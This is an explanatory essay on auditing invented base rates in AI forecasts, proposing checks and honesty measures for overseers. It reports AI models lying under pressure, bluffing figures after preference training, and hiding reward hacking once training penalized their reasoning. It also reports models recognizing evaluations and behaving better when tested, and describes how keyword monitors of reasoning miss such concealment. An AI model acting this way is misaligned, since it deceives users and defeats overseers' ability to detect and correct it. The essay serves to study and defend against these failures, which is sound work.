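Tracing a figure to a real page doesn't help if the page's content is false. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave forecasting systems a single fabricated news article. Depending on the model, the article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. A genuine article in the same position changed the forecast about a third as often.

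In that test, the article was already in the prompt. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions and let them run their own searches. The systems found the article in about 90% of runs, and it reversed between 22% and 74% of opposing forecasts, depending on the system and the subject. Asking the models to spot fabrications helped little, because they flagged nearly half of the genuine news as well as the false article.

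Average accuracy barely changed, because the false articles pushed some forecasts towards the truth and others away from it. Someone who judged these systems by their scores alone would therefore have missed the articles' effect.

*The Corroboration Illusion* reports similar effects on smaller models. One false article moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line, and ten moved 89%. Some of this comes from adding any article at all, since five balanced articles moved between 17% and 30%. Probabilities shifted by about 21 percentage points whether the article was attributed to a major news agency or an obscure website.

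Repeated reports can mislead even when nobody is lying. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) cites a study of British national newspapers in which most articles relied wholly or mainly on news agency copy or publicity material. Under journalists' two-source rule, sources must be independent, so five papers that print one agency report count as one source. Software that groups articles about the same event can't apply this rule, because it also groups articles by reporters who checked the facts independently. For a base rate, the overseer has to trace every article back to whoever counted the rail lines.

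### Checks that need no source

Some invented base rates are arithmetically impossible, and an overseer can find these using only the stated figures. In 2017 Nick Brown and James Heathers published the GRIM test, which detects averages that can't occur with the stated number of participants and also works for percentages. The overseer multiplies the percentage by the number of cases, rounds to the nearest whole case, converts back to a percentage, and checks whether the result matches. Suppose a model's output includes the claim that 23% of 41 lines opened on time. The nearest count is 9, but 9 of 41 is 22% and 10 of 41 is 24%, so no count gives 23%.

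With 41 lines, the count can be anything from 0 to 41, so only 42 of the 101 whole percentages can occur. A model that picked a whole percentage at random would pass 42% of the time. With one decimal place, only 42 of 1,001 values can occur, and a random pick would pass 4% of the time. The test rules out fewer percentages as the class grows, and with 100 or more cases every whole percentage is possible.

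A failed check does not prove that the base rate was invented. The author may have left out lines with missing dates or made a mistake. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that a related program called statcheck, which recalculates statistics in psychology papers, found at least one inconsistency in about half of them, and nobody thinks that many contain made-up data.

Base rates for related classes must also be consistent. If a model gives 9 of 41 lines as opening on time in one answer and 11 of the 13 underground ones in another, at least one of the claims is false. If s of n lines opened on time, the number that did so in any group of m of them must be at least m − (n − s) and at most s. The overall rate must also lie between the rates of the parts, so rates of 23% for underground lines and 40% for surface lines are inconsistent with 22% for all of them.

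Code should do these sums, because models often don't do them even when they can. Pradhan and Goley found that impossible statistics swayed models almost as much as valid ones. They also told the models to verify every source's numbers, but where this reduced trust in the impossible statistics, it also reduced trust in the valid ones. Having the models review each claim on its own worked better, but all six then criticized every claim, including the valid ones. A reviewer's complaint is therefore informative only if it identifies the specific error.

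Paleka and colleagues apply the same idea to forecasts themselves, asking a model logically related questions and measuring any inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives a 22% chance that the rail line opens on time and, when asked separately, an 85% chance that it opens late or never. A trader could sell a bet paying $1 on each outcome at those prices, collect $1.07, and pay out $1 whatever happened. Forecasters with fewer such inconsistencies tended to have better Brier scores, so the test gives some indication of accuracy years before a rail line opens. It gives much less indication of grounding, because a model that answers 22% and 78% is consistent whether or not there are 41 lines behind the 22%.

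An overseer can also ask a related question about the base rate in a new conversation, such as how many of the 41 lines opened late. If the answer isn't 32, something is wrong. If it is 32, the count may be real, or the model may have repeated its own invention, as the models in Zou and Liu's study repeated their errors.

### What a careful inventor would get past

An invented base rate such as "9 of 41, or 22%" passes the GRIM test because the percentage is calculated from the fraction. A model that keeps its figures in context can also make its nested classes agree and its forecasts add up. It can cite a real, relevant report and pass any test of whether the link works and suits the topic. An overseer with access to the report could catch this by checking whether it contains the figure, though this is harder if the report is long or behind a paywall.

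A more careful inventor would offer its own compilation of 41 real rail lines, with an opening date for each. False dates would look no different from true ones, so finding them would require independent records, which may not exist online for obscure lines. A model can write such a list in seconds, while a person might need days to check it. Checking a sample takes less work but is less likely to catch an inventor who changes only a few entries. If 2 of the 41 entries were false, a random check of 10 lines would miss both 57% of the time.

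Selection is even harder to catch. A model could use only true dates but leave out punctual lines until the rate fell to 22%. Every entry would be correct when looked up, so the overseer would have to reapply the membership rule to find the missing lines. Even a complete list can come from a reference class that fits the new line poorly.

There is no evidence that today's models routinely do anything this elaborate, and many of the problems are cruder, such as dead links, pages that don't contain the claim, and numbers from the wrong table. Simple checks catch many of these. An overseer who finds one still doesn't know whether the model made a mistake, guessed, or stated something it had reason to think was false.

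## Error, bluff or lie: what honesty evaluations can show

If an overseer finds that nobody ever counted the 41 rail lines, it still matters why the model wrote "9 of 41". If it misremembered something, a search tool might prevent the next mistake. If it had no count and gave one anyway, its other figures are suspect too, including any that happen to be right.

There are three possibilities.

- An error is a false statement that the model treats as true. It may have blended several articles about late rail projects into a count that none of them contains.
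- A bluff is a statement that the model makes without regard to whether it is true. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, apply to language models.
- A lie is a statement that contradicts what the model otherwise indicates it believes. "9 of 41" is a lie if the model answers "12 of 41" whenever it has no incentive to make the rate look lower.

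An invented base rate can be both a bluff and a lie, because it makes two claims. Stating that 9 of 41 lines opened on time also implies that somebody counted them. The stated figure is a bluff if the model has no belief about how many lines opened on time. If the model's other answers indicate that it has no information about such a count, the implied claim is a lie. Frankfurt similarly argued that people who bluff may not care what the facts are, but do misrepresent what they are doing.

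An invented base rate is often a failure of both knowledge and honesty. The model lacks this information, which is no fault in itself, but it gives a figure without disclosing that.

### Evidence of what a model believes

Whether language models have beliefs is controversial. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the difficulty by looking only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. It accepts any of three kinds of evidence for a belief.

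| Evidence | What it shows | Example in which the model writes "9 of 41" |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The prompt or a search result clearly states the fact | The ministry's list in the prompt shows 12 of 41 |
| Neutral question | The model states the fact once researchers remove an incentive to deny it and change as little else as possible | The model writes "9 of 41" for a group that opposes the line, but "12 of 41" when the request doesn't mention the group |
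| Training | The model did well on training text that it could predict only by learning the fact | Researchers trained the model on reports that give 12 of 41 |

By this definition, a true statement can count as a knowing falsehood. If the model believes the count is 12 but writes 9, it has been dishonest even if the count really is 9.

An overseer can check from the transcript alone whether the context contains a count that supports the figure. For a figure from memory, the overseer needs either a stable answer to neutral questions or relevant training text, which outsiders can rarely search. The evidence for a bluff is mostly the failure to find any of the three.

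Neutral questions can also mislead. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model believes instead of inducing it to lie. If a prompt mentions that the contractor is struggling, a lower figure might reflect a lower estimate rather than a lie. The paper also notes that models readily play roles, which makes deception much easier to induce, and that it is unclear whether playing a deceptive character counts as deception. Many forecasting prompts tell the model to act as a superforecaster, and an impressive-sounding fraction could be part of that role.

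### How MASK separates lying from inaccuracy

Many tests that developers present as measures of honesty mostly measure knowledge. A model that knows more will make fewer false statements, whether or not it is willing to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure knowledge and honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark*.

MASK has 1,500 examples, most of which concern a verifiable fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The researchers give the model a realistic task with an incentive to misstate the fact, such as writing a press statement. They then ask about the same fact three times without the incentive. For yes/no facts, they add two indirect questions. An AI judge identifies the value each answer implies, and a program compares the values.

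MASK counts a lie when the model's neutral answers agree with each other but not with what it wrote under pressure, and an inaccuracy when they agree with each other but not with the truth. The same example can be both. The researchers' hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

The table gives some of the results from March 2025.

| Model | Lied on a single attempt | Lied at least once in ten attempts | Accurate when asked neutrally |
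|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 67.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 82.2% |

Newer models have replaced all four and could have very different rates. The figures also don't estimate how often models lie in ordinary use, because Ren and colleagues chose situations that tend to produce lies.

Ren and colleagues checked MASK's lie labels by asking GPT-4o afterwards, in the same conversation but outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

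Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lied more (0.60). Smaller models lied less partly because a model can't lie about something it has no belief about. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in only 13.1% of cases but was accurate in only 23.0%. The link between size and lying weakened when the researchers left out cases in which the model had no consistent belief.

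MASK can detect when a model misreports a base rate it knows, but an invented base rate is typically one the model doesn't know. MASK does cover some frequencies, such as poverty rates, and one of its six categories is called "Fabricated Statistics". However, if a model gives a different count of punctual rail lines each time someone asks, MASK records "no belief" rather than a lie. A model could therefore invent a base rate for every such question and still get a perfect honesty score on them.

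### A measure of indifference

Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index is closer to what an overseer would need for bluffs. It compares how likely a model thinks various statements are with whether it asserts them:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief in each statement, from 0 to 1, and its claim, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if the model denies it. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% to four statements about rail lines.

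| Statements the model asserts | r | BI | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% and the 80% | 0.99 | 0.01 | Sincere |
| The 20% and the 10% | −0.99 | 0.01 | Lying |
| The 90% and the 10% | 0 | 1 | Bluffing |

Lying gives a low index because a liar has to keep track of the truth. Honest errors also give a low index because the model asserts what it believes.

The index needs many statements, so it can't classify a single "9 of 41", and it is undefined for a model that asserts everything. Its accuracy is limited by the estimate of the model's belief, which Liang and colleagues take from the probability the model gives each option in a multiple-choice question. Plečko and colleagues found that a similar method gave less accurate frequencies than asking the model for them.

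### Asking again in a fresh conversation

An overseer could open a new conversation and ask how many comparable lines opened on time and what the source is. If the model misremembered a real review, it may give the same figure and name the review. A bluffing model may give a different figure or reply that it knows of no count. If the model reliably gives some other figure, the overseer should look for a reason it misstated the rate the first time.

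The new conversation removes any pressure to stay consistent. One of MASK's categories, "Doubling Down", tests whether models stand by a falsehood they have already told. But the new conversation also removes access to the earlier reasoning, so the model can't report where "9 of 41" came from. It can only report whether it can name a source now, and it may invent one.

Consistent answers are weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose a model has no count to draw on but writes "9 of 41" 60% of the time. There is a 22% chance (0.6³) that three fresh conversations will all produce that answer. Zou and Liu found that models repeated nearly the same errors however often they were asked. Inconsistent answers are more informative, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday.

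GPT-4o's admissions in the MASK study give some reason to expect that follow-up questions can work. But those admissions concerned facts on which the model had a stable belief, and a model with no such belief may answer follow-up questions less reliably.

### Asking about classes nobody has counted

If nobody has counted a class of cases, a model without tools can't know the base rate for that class, so any exact figure it presents as a finding must be invented. For example, an overseer might ask what share of rail lines with an odd number of stations opened on time in leap years. The model could honestly answer "I don't know of a count" or "perhaps a fifth, but that is a guess", but not "7 of 31".

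In part of Liang and colleagues' study, a model acted as a shopping assistant with private information about products. The information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left this out. The researchers tested Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly.

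| What the model claimed | Before, feature unknown | After, feature unknown | Before, feature absent | After, feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% | 26.3% | 6.3% |
| Product lacks the feature | 16.8% | 5.8% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

When the information was missing, the share of definite claims rose from 37.7% to 90.3%. These claims are bluffs, although Liang and colleagues call the positive ones deception. The positive claims about products that lacked the feature are lies by the context test, because the facts were in the model's context.

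The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than much more confused about it. The training aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, so the result shows that such training can produce bluffing, not that current models bluff 90% of the time. The study also involved product features rather than frequencies.

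Zou and Liu's result suggests the opposite. When they hid the names of the features, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped giving specific numbers. A model may recognize more easily that it has no information about "feature_1" than that it has never seen the count for rail lines, a subject its training data covers at length.

The main difficulty with this test is showing that nobody has counted a class. One solution is to use unpublished combinations from a raw dataset, as Renda and colleagues did, so that only the researchers know the true rate. The test also needs some classes with well-known published rates, because otherwise a model that always replied "unknown" would get a perfect score.

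### Demanding a number and allowing "unknown"

Another way to look for bluffs is to ask each question twice, once demanding a number and once saying that "unknown" is an acceptable answer. If a model answers "9 of 41" to the first version and "unknown" to the second, it probably gave the fraction only because the question demanded a number.

This doesn't make the first answer dishonest, because Crane and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet always to give a figure, and a model that follows such an instruction is guessing on request. The guess becomes a bluff if the model could have labeled the number as a guess but presented it as a count.

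Comparing the two sets of answers can also separate bluffs from errors. Suppose a model gives 200 base rates on demand and withdraws 120 of them when it may answer "unknown". If the 80 it keeps are much more accurate than the 120 it withdraws, the model can roughly distinguish its accurate figures from its inaccurate ones, and stating the 120 as findings was a bluff. If the two groups are equally inaccurate, it can't make that distinction, and its false figures look more like errors.

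Giving a model permission to be honest may not be enough to prevent lies. In the MASK study, adding a request for honesty to the system prompt raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, but the models still told many lies.

Offering "unknown" as an answer can also create an incentive. If training has rewarded caution, the model may answer "unknown" even for rates it knows. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore require that the neutral version of a prompt contain no competing incentive, which is hard to guarantee.

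### Undisclosed gaps and hallucination rates

An AI forecaster can also mislead by leaving something out. It might look for the ministry's list, find that the link is dead, and give 22% without mentioning the search or the dead link. It would have said nothing false, so MASK, which counts only explicit falsehoods, would not record a lie. If it also wrote "9 of 41", the most useful thing for an overseer to know would be that it couldn't open the list.

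*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is the model least likely to hallucinate, according to benchmarks. A model could have a low hallucination rate because it knows more or because it admits ignorance more often. Only admitting ignorance would help with a question about a class that nobody has counted.

### What happened when training acted on the reasoning

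Sometimes the best evidence of a bluff is a sentence in the model's written reasoning, such as "I don't have a count, so I'll say 9 of 41". Developers might be tempted to penalize models for writing such sentences.

Google tested the effect of similar pressure in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google looked at reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that score well on a task without doing it properly. The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61% over the course of training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

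If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end. The silent ones would have risen from 112 to 459, and the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to 801. Someone monitoring the model by searching for suspicious words would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the other run. An earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring*, found that light pressure of this kind could produce more capable and better-behaved models. But with enough pressure, models learned to hide their intentions, as the blogger thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

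Training on the reasoning doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI found that some of the AI graders it used in training had accidentally been able to read models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI's measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls this moderately strong evidence that the training did no important damage, but cautions that a general measure could miss the loss of something rare. If a model had mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1% of those attempts and then learned not to, the measure might not have changed. Admissions that a base rate is made up could be just as rare.

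Penalizing admissions in the reasoning would be a poor way to train against invented base rates, because a model could avoid the penalty by still inventing the figures but no longer admitting it. Overseers would then find it harder to tell bluffs and lies from errors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* makes the same point more generally, that misbehaviour can look unintentional if the written reasoning is misleading.

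Penalizing unsupported figures only in the final answer, and not in the reasoning, would be safer but still has risks. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning. A model might also learn to leave the invented base rate, "9 of 41", out of its answer while still basing the 22% forecast on it.

### Models that recognize tests

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when it is being tested as when it isn't, which has become doubtful. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Checking the model's output for signs that it suspects a test would therefore miss most cases.

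A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Hobbhahn, a researcher at the evaluation company Apollo Research, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. GPT-6 Astra expressed such awareness much more often than its predecessor, according to the newsletter Transformer. Apollo tested the model before its release and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment.

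If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the test could greatly underestimate how often it invents base rates. Suppose a model invents figures for 40% of the classes that nobody has counted in ordinary use, but for only 5% when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of the test questions, the measured rate will be 12% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%), less than a third of the rate in ordinary use. Questions about leap years and odd numbers of stations may be especially easy to recognize as tests, because few real users would ask them.

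A bad result on an honesty evaluation is more trustworthy than a good one, because a model that invents base rates even when it suspects a test probably does so in ordinary use too, unless it treats the test as a game. If a model admits ignorance on every test question, it may be honest, or it may have learned what evaluators want to see.

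## Proposed checks for calibration and honesty evaluations

An overseer who sees "9 of 41" needs to know whether anyone counted the lines, how many there were, and whether the model used the result. Researchers have tests for each of these. The procedure below is a new proposal that combines them into a single audit. Most of its parts have precedents, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

The model fills in a short declaration for every base rate it gives. The evaluator then checks a sample of the declarations and calculates four measures.

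### What the model declares

| Field | What the model enters | Made-up entry for the rail line |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Counted, recalled, estimated or "no count available" | Counted |
| Membership rule | Which cases belong, and what the outcome is | Urban rail lines of at least 10 km that opened in the country from 2005 to 2024; "on time" means by the date in the approved plan |
| Count | Cases with the outcome, and all cases | 9 of 41 |
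| Source | The address and the table or page, with a saved copy | The transport ministry's list of completed projects |
| Date | The publication date, and the day the model read the source | March 2026; read in November 2026 |
| 95% range | Where the model expects the underlying rate to lie | 12% to 37% |

"Invented" isn't one of the options, because few models would choose it. The evaluator assigns that label after checking.

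The closest existing format is the AuditForecast form from Cao and colleagues. The agent explains how it reached its starting probability in a single free-text field, with no separate field for a count or a membership rule. The instructions also let the agent start from a "qualitative assessment" if no quantitative model fits, so it can complete the form without naming any cases. The declaration could replace the free-text field whenever the starting probability is a base rate.

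Software should mark which numbers have been checked. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* describes a system in which the model attaches an identifier to each figure it takes from a database. A separate program compares the figure with the database record, and the app displays a mark only if they match. A model can't get the mark by writing "verified", and any number without an identifier stays unverified. An evaluator could likewise treat every base rate that appears in an explanation but not in a declaration as unverified.

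A blank field should count as a failure. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents hold back when they should. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it held back but didn't tell the user. The benchmark scores these runs as failures because silence gives the user nothing to act on. An entry of "No count available" is useful because the user then knows to treat the forecast as a judgement.

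### Scoring "no count available"

A model will report that it has no count only if the scoring allows it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose giving partial credit for declining to answer and stating the scoring rule in the prompt. An evaluator could apply this to declarations by giving 1 point for a count that can be reproduced, t points for "no count available" and 0 for a count that fails the check. If a model estimates that its count has a probability p of passing, its expected score for declaring the count is p, so it should do so only if p is greater than t. Setting t at 0.75 sets the same threshold as giving nothing for "no count available" and deducting 3 points for a failed count, because the equivalent penalty is t / (1 − t).

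Suppose a test covers 100 classes, and published counts exist for 50 of them. If each "no count available" answer earns t = 0.75, a model that finds 45 of the counts and gives that answer for the other 55 classes scores 45 + 0.75 × 55 = 86.25. A model that finds the same 45 but invents counts for the rest scores 45. A guess labeled as a guess should also earn t, because the model isn't claiming that anyone counted.

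The weakness of this rule is that a model could score 75 by answering "no count available" every time. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models do something similar. With a stated threshold of 75%, telling them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than a percentage point.

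Larger models may do better. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored higher by always abstaining. An evaluator should therefore try at least two thresholds and report results for counted and uncounted classes separately.

### Reproducible share and recount error

The first measure is the share of declared counts that someone else can reproduce:

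R = r / d

Here d is the number of declared counts the evaluator checked, and r is the number that a checker reproduced by applying the membership rule to the source. Borderline cases require some tolerance, and 5% or one case, whichever is larger, is reasonable. A declared count of 9 of 41 would then pass if the checker found 8 to 10 punctual lines among 39 to 43. The evaluator should fix the tolerance in advance. Counts that the checker couldn't test, for example because the source is behind a paywall, belong in a separate total.

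The second measure is how far the stated rates are from the recounted ones:

E = (1/m) Σ |bᵢ − cᵢ|

Here bᵢ is the stated base rate, cᵢ is the recounted one, and m is the number of base rates with a recount. E also works for recalled and estimated rates, which have no declared count to reproduce. The average of bᵢ − cᵢ is also worth reporting, because it shows whether the errors lean one way. The errors leaned low in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which asked models what percentage of various groups of Americans had some health condition or habit. The median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

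An invented count that happens to give the right rate scores badly on R and well on E. An overseer could accept the rate, but shouldn't give it more weight because of the made-up cases.

### Pass-through

The third measure tests whether the model used the base rate, by substituting a different one and changing nothing else in the prompt. The natural scale for the result is log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that:

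L(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 22% has −1.27, and 78% has +1.27. Pass-through is the change in the forecast's log odds divided by the change in the base rate's:

T = (L(p₂) − L(p₁)) / (L(b₂) − L(b₁))

The b's are the original and substituted base rates, and the p's are the model's forecasts with each. T is 0 if the forecast does not change when the base rate changes, and 1 if it moves fully with the base rate.

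In log odds, strong additional evidence doesn't lower the pass-through by itself, because it adds the same amount whatever the base rate is. If good news about construction doubles the odds, a base rate of 22% becomes a forecast of 36%, and a base rate of 36% becomes a forecast of 53%. The forecasts are as far apart in log odds as the base rates are, so T is 1.

A pass-through below 1 is legitimate in several situations:

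- The other evidence already includes the base rate. An engineer's estimate of the opening date probably takes into account how often such lines are late, and a model that relies on the estimate shouldn't count those delays twice.
- The other evidence makes the class irrelevant. Once the line is finished and has passed its safety tests, the punctuality of rail lines in general no longer matters much.
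- The class is small. A forecaster who blends the count with a broader rate, as actuaries do, gives it a weight of only Z = n / (n + k). With 41 cases and k = 20, Z is 0.67, and the pass-through will be close to that.

Before running the test, the evaluator should write down the pass-through they expect. Z is a good default when nothing else in the prompt replaces the base rate.

This measure has precedents. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) models how people learn from cues and puts a weight on the log odds of the outcome's base rate. A weight of 1 means the base rate is fully used, and a lower weight means base-rate neglect. The paper's model also has a factor that scales the response to all the evidence. An AI model that reacts weakly to all evidence would therefore have a low pass-through even if it didn't neglect base rates in particular. An evaluator can check for this by also changing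 another piece of evidence.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses the same kind of substitution on checklists and other structures that models write before answering. It keeps the question fixed, edits the structure, and tests whether the answer changes to match. Each of these edits implies one correct new answer. How much an answer should change after a base rate is edited is a matter of judgement, so the evaluator has to state an expected value.

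### Stated uncertainty and the number of cases

The fourth measure compares the model's 95% range with the cases behind it. A range with width w around a rate b is about what we would expect from

m = 15.4 × b(1 − b) / w²

cases, where 15.4 is (2 × 1.96)², from the usual formula for a 95% interval. The range of 12% to 37% has a width of 0.25, so m is 15.4 × 0.22 × 0.78 / 0.0625, or about 42. This is close to 41, so the range is consistent with the declared count. The support ratio divides the number of cases in the recount, n, by this number:

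S = n / m

A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence matches its data. A ratio below 1 means the range is too narrow, and a ratio of 0 means there were no cases.

With many declarations, an evaluator can also calculate coverage, the share of ranges that contain the recounted rate. Coverage should be about 95%. The models Hobor and colleagues tested fell far short, and newer ones may not be much better. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests AI agents on data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges for the size of an effect contained the true value 46% of the time.

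Evaluators can correct for overconfidence if it is consistent. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the questions to measure how large the errors were relative to the width of each range, then widened the ranges on the remaining questions to match. Coverage then came close to 95% in most cases. For example, if 95% of errors are smaller than 1.2 times the width of the stated range, a range of 12% to 37% around 22% should become 22% plus or minus 30 points, or 0% to 52% after cutting it off at zero. From that range, a reader can conclude little more than that the line is somewhat more likely to be late than on time.

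### Auditing the rail line

In the specimen, the model forecasts 22% and declares the entries in the table above. All the audit results here are made up.

The ministry's list exists and has 41 entries, so the declaration passes a quick check. But 27 of the entries are station renovations and short extensions, which don't meet the membership rule. That leaves 14 lines, 5 of which opened on time, or 36%. The checker can't find a way to count the list that gives 9.

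To measure pass-through, the evaluator puts the declared base rate in the prompt along with the other evidence, and runs it 20 times. The average forecast is 22%. With the base rate changed to 36%, it is 23%:

T = (L(0.23) − L(0.22)) / (L(0.36) − L(0.22)) = 0.057 / 0.690 = 0.08

| Measure | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Count reproduced | No: 5 of 14, not 9 of 41 | Most of the declared cases are not in the class |
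| Recount error | 14 points | The stated rate is too low |
| Pass-through | 0.08, against an expected 0.67 | The model hardly used the base rate |
| Support ratio | 14 / 42 = 0.33 | The range is as narrow as three times the data would justify |

The recounted rate of 36% is just inside the declared range of 12% to 37%, so this declaration would have passed a test of coverage alone, even though 27 of its 41 cases don't belong.

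A single pass-through result from a small substitution is imprecise. With differences of 6 points between runs, as in *The Corroboration Illusion*, the 95% interval for T runs from about −0.2 to 0.3. That rules out the expected 0.67 but leaves open whether the model used the base rate at all. A larger substitution narrows the interval. Suppose the evaluator changes the count to 32 of 41, or 78%, and the average forecast rises to 26%. T is then 0.09, with an interval of about 0.01 to 0.16. If the forecast stays at 22% when "78" appears only as the project number, the small rise probably isn't just anchoring.

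An overseer can now make an estimate from the real cases. Suppose 30% of all large transport projects in the country open on time, and the overseer judges that this broader rate deserves the weight of 20 cases. Then

Z = 14 / (14 + 20) = 0.41

estimate = 0.41 × 36% + 0.59 × 30% = 32%

The choice of k makes little difference here, since the estimate is 34% with k = 5 and 31% with k = 100. When the two rates are further apart, it helps to let past recounts determine how much weight a model's own figures get. Zou and Liu found that a wrong estimate from a model did about a quarter as much harm when the data determined its weight.

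The 22% could still be right after the audit, because the model may have good evidence of construction delays that it didn't mention. That evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 0.6 to lower the probability from 32% to 22%. The overseer can ask the model for the evidence and judge whether it justifies a change that large. Until then, the 22% is unexplained, and the overseer has only the model's record on similar questions to judge it by.

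### Adding the measures to a calibration test

A calibration test already collects forecasts and outcomes, so the evaluator only has to add the model's declarations of where its base rates came from and report scores separately for each origin. The evaluator should split the base rates declared as counted into those that the checker reproduced and those that failed the check. This would provide evidence on whether forecasts with invented base rates are less accurate, which researchers haven't settled.

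The groups will contain different questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose forecasts with reproduced counts score 0.08 and those with "no count available" score 0.20, where lower is better. If 10% of the events in the first group happened and 50% of those in the second did, a forecaster who gave those percentages every time would have scored 0.09 and 0.25. The model improved on this baseline by 11% in the first group and 20% in the second, so its forecasts without counts added more beyond the base rate.

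Detecting an error as large as the gap between 22% and 30% takes about 180 resolved forecasts per group, so a 500-question test could support two or three groups, but not six.

Requiring the declaration might improve or worsen the forecasts. Cao and colleagues' agents forecast at least as well with a form as without one, but their form required less detail about base rates. Evaluators could require the declaration on a random half of the questions and compare the scores for the two halves.

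### Adding them to an honesty test

An honesty test should include classes that nobody has counted. Letting models decline isn't enough to stop them from inventing answers. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on microbes with made-up names, using a prompt that let them answer "NA" if they didn't know the species. They gave a classification instead of "NA" 33.6% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, a small model, to 92%, so capability doesn't explain the differences.

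Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, did something similar with commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. They included 18 "canary" questions whose answers were not in the documents. All three products were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they chose to answer, but one product answered 98% of the canaries and another answered 17%. Any answer to a canary counted as a violation, even a correct one. Half of the canary answers from OpenAI's product were correct, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed them. (The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes the product with the lowest rate.)

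Evaluations should pair each question about a class whose outcomes have been counted with an otherwise similar question about a class whose outcomes haven't. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design for its mathematics test, which has 50 pairs in each category. The questions in a pair use the same operation and differ only in whether an answer exists. For rail lines, one question could ask how many underground lines opened on time, which the ministry publishes, and the other could ask the same about lines whose project director left during construction. Real users might ask either question, so neither should look much like a test.

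The counted classes should include some that a model can't have memorized, like the random combinations Renda and colleagues used. They kept a combination only if it had enough cases and moved the average by at least 5%. Without the second requirement, a model could do well by repeating the overall average.

Three made-up models show why the results need two columns.

| Model | Gives a count for uncounted classes | Gives a reproducible count for counted classes |
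|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 80% |
| C | 5% | 75% |

A single honesty score based on the first column would rank Model A first, but Model A invents no base rates only because it never gives any. Model B has slightly more knowledge than Model C but invents far more base rates.

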